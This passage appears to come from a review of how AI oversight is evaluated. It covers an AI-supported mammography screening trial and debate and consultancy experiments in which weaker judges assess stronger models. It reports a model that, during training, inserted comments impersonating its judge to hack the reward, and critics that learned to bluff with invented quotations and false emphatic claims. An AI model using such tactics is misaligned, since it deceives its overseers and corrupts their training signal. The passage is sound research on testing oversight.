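Adding readers helps either way. Giving each reader different cases helps further but requires 20 times as many reference answers. Hillis and Schartz describe the same trade-off in medicine, where researchers have to establish each patient's true diagnosis. For AI output, a test suite may provide thousands of reference answers quickly, but an expert may need hours to check one legal memo or scientific argument.

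### A trial that counted the cancers that appeared later

Even a large reader study usually contains far more disease than ordinary screening does, so the prevalence effect can distort its results. A field trial avoids this problem, but the FDA warns that it may need an impractical number of patients when the disease is rare. In a Swedish field trial of breast cancer screening, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*). In the AI-supported group, an AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers.

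The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening doesn't find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years. The table combines these results with the detection and workload figures in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
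| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Catch rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | |

The trial measured how AI and people performed together at the real prevalence of cancer, and it included the labour saved. It also counted misses that nobody had noticed at screening, which most tests of AI oversight can't do. The catch rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of that number and the interval cancers, which gives 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%.

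This catch rate could also rise if screening found more harmless cancers. Even with no fall in interval cancers, finding 6.4 cancers would have raised it to 78.4%, so extra detections alone account for about two-thirds of the improvement. Some of those cancers might never have caused symptoms. The expert panel thinks most of the benefit is genuine, because the extra cancers were mainly small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues also found a higher catch rate for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue.

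Interval cancers are harder to inflate in this way, but they are rare. The 12% reduction was not statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly lie between a 35% reduction and an 18% increase. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI-supported method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they did. Proving that it reduces interval cancers would take a much larger trial. If the true rates match the measured ones, the trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

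The trial randomised women, not radiologists, and its confidence intervals for interval cancers reflect only chance variation among the women. They don't account for the possibility that other radiologists would work less well with the AI. The trial also can't show how much of the benefit came from the choice between one and two readers and how much from the AI's help with detection.

The trial was also slow. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, could compare detection and false alarms, but counting interval cancers required waiting up to two years after each woman's screening. The first women joined in April 2021, and the results on interval cancers came out in January 2026. A software company that randomly assigned code changes to two methods of review, as Meta could do with RADAR, might have to wait a year to discover security holes, and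 by then it would probably have replaced the AI model it was testing.

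## Debate experiments: does the judge reward the honest side?

A reader study measures whether a tool makes its users more accurate. Developers who train an AI on a judge's verdicts also need to know whether the AI is rewarded more for arguing for the truth than for arguing for a falsehood. Debate experiments try to measure this.

### Debate and consultancy

In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks an answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed debate in 2018, assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so the debater with the true answer should usually win. Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer that the experimenter has assigned, often at random, and the judge can question the AI.

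Early studies scored these protocols by judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge chose the right answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used QuALITY, the reading test from the sandwiching experiment. The AIs could read the story and the judges couldn't, but software checked the AIs' quotations against the text.

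| Judge accuracy | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the AIs more persuasive, mainly by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and having a model choose the one most likely to convince a judge. AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did.

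*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and images, using AI judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned an answer to defend.

### A judge who believes everything

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong score. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, it argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. A judge who always believed the model would therefore be more than 90% accurate while providing no oversight, and would still believe the model if it started to lie.

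They also think random consultancy is too easy for debate to beat. A judge in a debate always hears a case for the right answer, but half of the time a judge in random consultancy hears only a case for the wrong one.

Their alternative is the agent score difference, the reward an AI gets for arguing for the truth minus the reward it gets for arguing for the falsehood:

agent score difference = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false).

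Here *p*(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and *p*(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after an AI has argued for it. These come from two separate runs, so they needn't add up to 1. If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6 = −0.22 + 0.51 = 0.29. A judge who believes everything gives both a probability of 1, so the score is log 1 − log 1 = 0.

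Without the logarithms, this is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. If a judge accepts 80% of true answers and 60% of false ones, the false-alarm rate is 20% and the catch rate is 40%. The difference is 20 points, the same as the difference between the two acceptance rates. A judge who believes everything therefore also stands out on balanced accuracy, with a score of 50%, and on plain accuracy if the experimenter assigns answers at random. The objection to judge accuracy is strongest when the AI chooses its own side.

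Taking logarithms can change a ranking, because the score then depends on the ratio of the two probabilities rather than the difference between them. A judge who gives 0.30 and 0.15 scores 0.69, while one who gives 0.90 and 0.60 scores only 0.41, even though the second judge's gap is twice as large. Reporting both probabilities avoids this problem.

### The first results with the new score

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested their measure on 100 school mathematics problems, each with one correct answer and one plausible wrong answer written by an AI. GPT-4o mini was the only judge. The five agent configurations were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. All these models are now outdated.

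The results use squared errors instead of logarithms, because a logarithm becomes infinite when a judge gives a probability of zero. Under this formula, the score is twice the difference between the two probabilities, so it ranges from −2 to 2.

| Protocol | Agent score difference | Gap between the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| The judge answers alone | 1.24 | 62 points |
| The judge reads one argument for one side | 1.23 | 61 points |
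| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points |

In the first row, the AI is rewarded for agreeing with what the judge already thought. Debate did only slightly better. In the versions where both debaters argued at the same time, the judge's average probability for the correct answer was four to five points higher than without debate. The paper calls the experiment small and demonstrative.

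The judge did far worse with a consultant than alone, whereas in the experiment by Khan and colleagues consultancy raised people's accuracy from 60% to 78%. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. Someone who hasn't read a story can learn from verified quotations even if a biased consultant chose them, but a judge who can solve a mathematics problem has less to learn from a consultant and can be talked out of the right answer.

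Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues attribute the damage to the back-and-forth questioning, since a single argument didn't cause it. But the instructions also differed. The researchers told the consultants that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct, and told the AIs that wrote single arguments to expect an opponent.

The measure also has more basic limits. The AIs lied because the experimenters told them to, and a model that had learned to deceive might lie better. The experimenters also had to know the true answer to assign the sides, so the score can only come from questions that are already settled. Finally, an average can hide rare failures. The researchers suggest also looking at the protocol's worst scores, since a single piece of vulnerable code could be enough for a catastrophe.

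### Models may argue better for what they believe

The agent score difference assumes that a model argues about as well for a falsehood as for the truth. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, found a reason to doubt this. They asked four models for their views on moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, and kept 145 questions on which each model's view stayed the same when the question was reworded. The models then argued both sides before an AI judge, and all four were more persuasive when they defended the view they had given earlier.

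If the same is true of factual questions, part of the agent score difference comes from models being worse at arguing for what they don't believe. Training a model to argue equally well for either side would remove that part, and the score would fall even though neither the judge nor the protocol had changed. A score measured on today's models could therefore overstate how well the protocol would work against a more skilled liar. The score also depends on which answer is correct, rather than which one the model believes. If a model believes a wrong answer, it might argue better for that answer, and the score on that question could be negative even though no debater lied.

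The evidence for this effect is weak, however, because the judge tended to favor one side of a question. In debates where both sides argued at once, it chose the same side 84.5% of the time, whichever models were arguing. If the judge mostly favored the sides the debaters believed, they would have won more often when arguing for their beliefs, even if their arguments were no better. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments without being told the models' views, it rated those that went against a model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. A better test would record the judge's view before the debate and use only questions on which it favored neither side.

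### Judges who begin with wrong beliefs

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did record judges' opinions before the debate. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. Each person chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. The researchers collected 507 human judgements across five experiments.

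The table shows the people who judged a debate alone, and some of the AI judges that had no beliefs imposed on them.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

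A separate group of people who questioned a consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The 16-point gain for debate is probably too high. Guessing between two statements gives 50% accuracy, and this group started below that. If that was partly bad luck, their accuracy would have risen when they answered again, whatever they had read in between. Two other groups, who read a debate before discussing it, started near 50% and gained 11 and 4 points, but neither gain was significant after correction for multiple tests. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged a debate alone and 80 questioned a consultant. Afterwards, the debate group was 9 points more accurate than the consultancy group, with a margin of error of about 15 points. Debate probably helped people, but the study can't establish how much more it helped than consultancy.

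The AI judges had less to gain because they already had most of the facts. Carro and colleagues therefore also assigned AI judges a true or a false belief about each topic. When assigned false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13% correct before the debates to 8% after them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 20%. The models were told both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The researchers acknowledge that the models may therefore have kept some wrong answers because they were following instructions.

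After consultancy, Claude Sonnet 4's average accuracy fell by only 3.5 points, but that average combined two larger changes in opposite directions. Accuracy rose from 11% to 21% where the model had started with false beliefs, and fell from 92% to 75% where it had started with true ones. Shi and colleagues' average also combined opposite changes, which appeared when they split their results by whether the AI was right. The consultant argued for the true statement in half of the sessions and the false one in the other half, and evidently swayed the judge in both directions.

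### How often critics endorse wrong answers

In the debates so far, someone always argued against the wrong answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic agree with the solution. A strong model solved a programming problem or visual puzzle, and a second copy of that model, the critic, argued that the solution was right or that it was wrong. A weaker model then judged the solution, and a developer could use its verdict as a training reward. In the comparison condition, the first model defended its own solution without a critic.

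They scored the verdicts by macro-F1, the average of the F1 score for recognising correct solutions and the F1 score for recognising wrong ones. The critics' error rates below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Strong model and judge | Wrong solutions the critic endorsed | Correct solutions the critic rejected | Change in the judge's macro-F1 with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 22% | 1% | +14.0 |
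| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 27% | 5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 37% | 16% | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 51% | 3% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 53% | 4% | +1.4 |

The changes in the third and fifth rows are not statistically significant, and the gain in the second row shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge.

The judge working with Opus 4.6 gained the most, even though that critic endorsed half of the wrong solutions. Whether a judge improved depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at recognising errors. The critic was better in the three pairs that improved, and about as good as the unaided judge in the other two.

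The judge also had to check what the critic wrote. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict without a critic, it did some checking of its own in 67–82% of cases, but with a critic it did so in only 16–31%. These figures come from an AI reviewer whose labels nobody checked, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Where debate helped, the judge accepted wrong solutions about as often as the critic endorsed them. With Gemini as the critic, both rates were 8.3% of all puzzles. With Opus, the critic endorsed a wrong solution on 20.2% and the judge accepted one on 18.5%. A developer who knows how many errors the critic misses can therefore estimate how many the judge will still miss. Arguments after the opening statements made little difference. In the pairs that improved, judges who read only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who read the whole debate 94–99% of the time.

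### Training a model on the verdicts

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on a judge's verdicts, which Elasky and colleagues did not do. (RLAIF is RLHF with an AI judge in place of people.) The model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, solved hard mathematics problems, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged its solutions. The solver's reward was the share of eight verdicts that accepted the solution. In the debate version, the same model also learned to write critiques arguing that the solution was wrong, and the critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

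Without a critic, the training reward rose while the solutions got worse, which is also a danger when training on human approval. The model started inserting comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of solutions had them by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as correlated with the truth as before, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on correct answers. The two-point gain is modest, but the stability matters more, because a developer without an answer key would not know when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

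The critic's reward was flawed because it rewarded rejecting correct solutions as well as wrong ones. One version of the instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely by the end. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. The researchers had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which also left less room to explain a subtle error.

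Measuring the agent score difference would have revealed this problem. For the critic, this is the difference between its reward for attacking wrong solutions and its reward for attacking correct ones. A critic that wins nearly every time earns almost the same reward in both cases, so the difference is close to zero.

When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its answers to 50 words, the critic learned to bluff. It invented quotations and put false claims in bold or capitals, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply brought the model's accuracy almost back to the level it reached with the stronger judge. Replies made no difference to the verdicts Elasky and colleagues collected, but they may matter more once the critic has learned to bluff through training.

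### When persuasiveness helps the judge

If both sides of a debate become more persuasive by the same amount, the gains cancel out. Khan and colleagues rated their debaters in Elo points, as OpenAI did with its critics, so the judge's accuracy depends only on the gap between the two sides. If the truthful side leads by 100 points, the judge is right 64% of the time. Adding 300 points to both sides doesn't change that, but widening the lead to 200 points raises accuracy to 76%. Khan and colleagues found that the truthful side's lead widened as debaters became more persuasive.

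When a consultant becomes more persuasive, no opponent offsets the gain. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained on human feedback already argue well for correct answers, so searching for more persuasive arguments mostly strengthens the case for wrong answers.

Their result for debate also depended on the quotation checker. They point out that without it, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was correct. And choosing the best of 16 arguments puts much less pressure on a model than training does. The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained discovered tricks that such a search might never find.

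People can also be swayed by rhetorical tricks that only one side uses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested 369 people, who each read an AI debate about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to add jargon, logical fallacies, length or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's judgement. The rewrites moved verdicts 8.6 points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the rewritten side, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

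Only 30% of participants could identify which side had used the tricks. Those participants chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. People were right more often when the side with the true answer spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%), but there were only four stories and each was always presented in the same order, so differences between the stories may explain the gap.

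Of the participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This is only a correlation, since better reasoners may pay more attention to evidence. But the result fits the other experiments, in which persuasive arguments helped judges who could check the claims and hear a capable reply. The judges in the QuALITY debates could do both. Consultancy gave judges no opposing side, and the weakened mathematics judge could check very little.

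Developers can test their own judges with the design Liu and colleagues used, which makes the case for the true answer more persuasive in some debates and the case for the false answer more persuasive in others, without changing the evidence. If both changes move verdicts by the same amount, the judge is rewarding persuasion regardless of which side is right.
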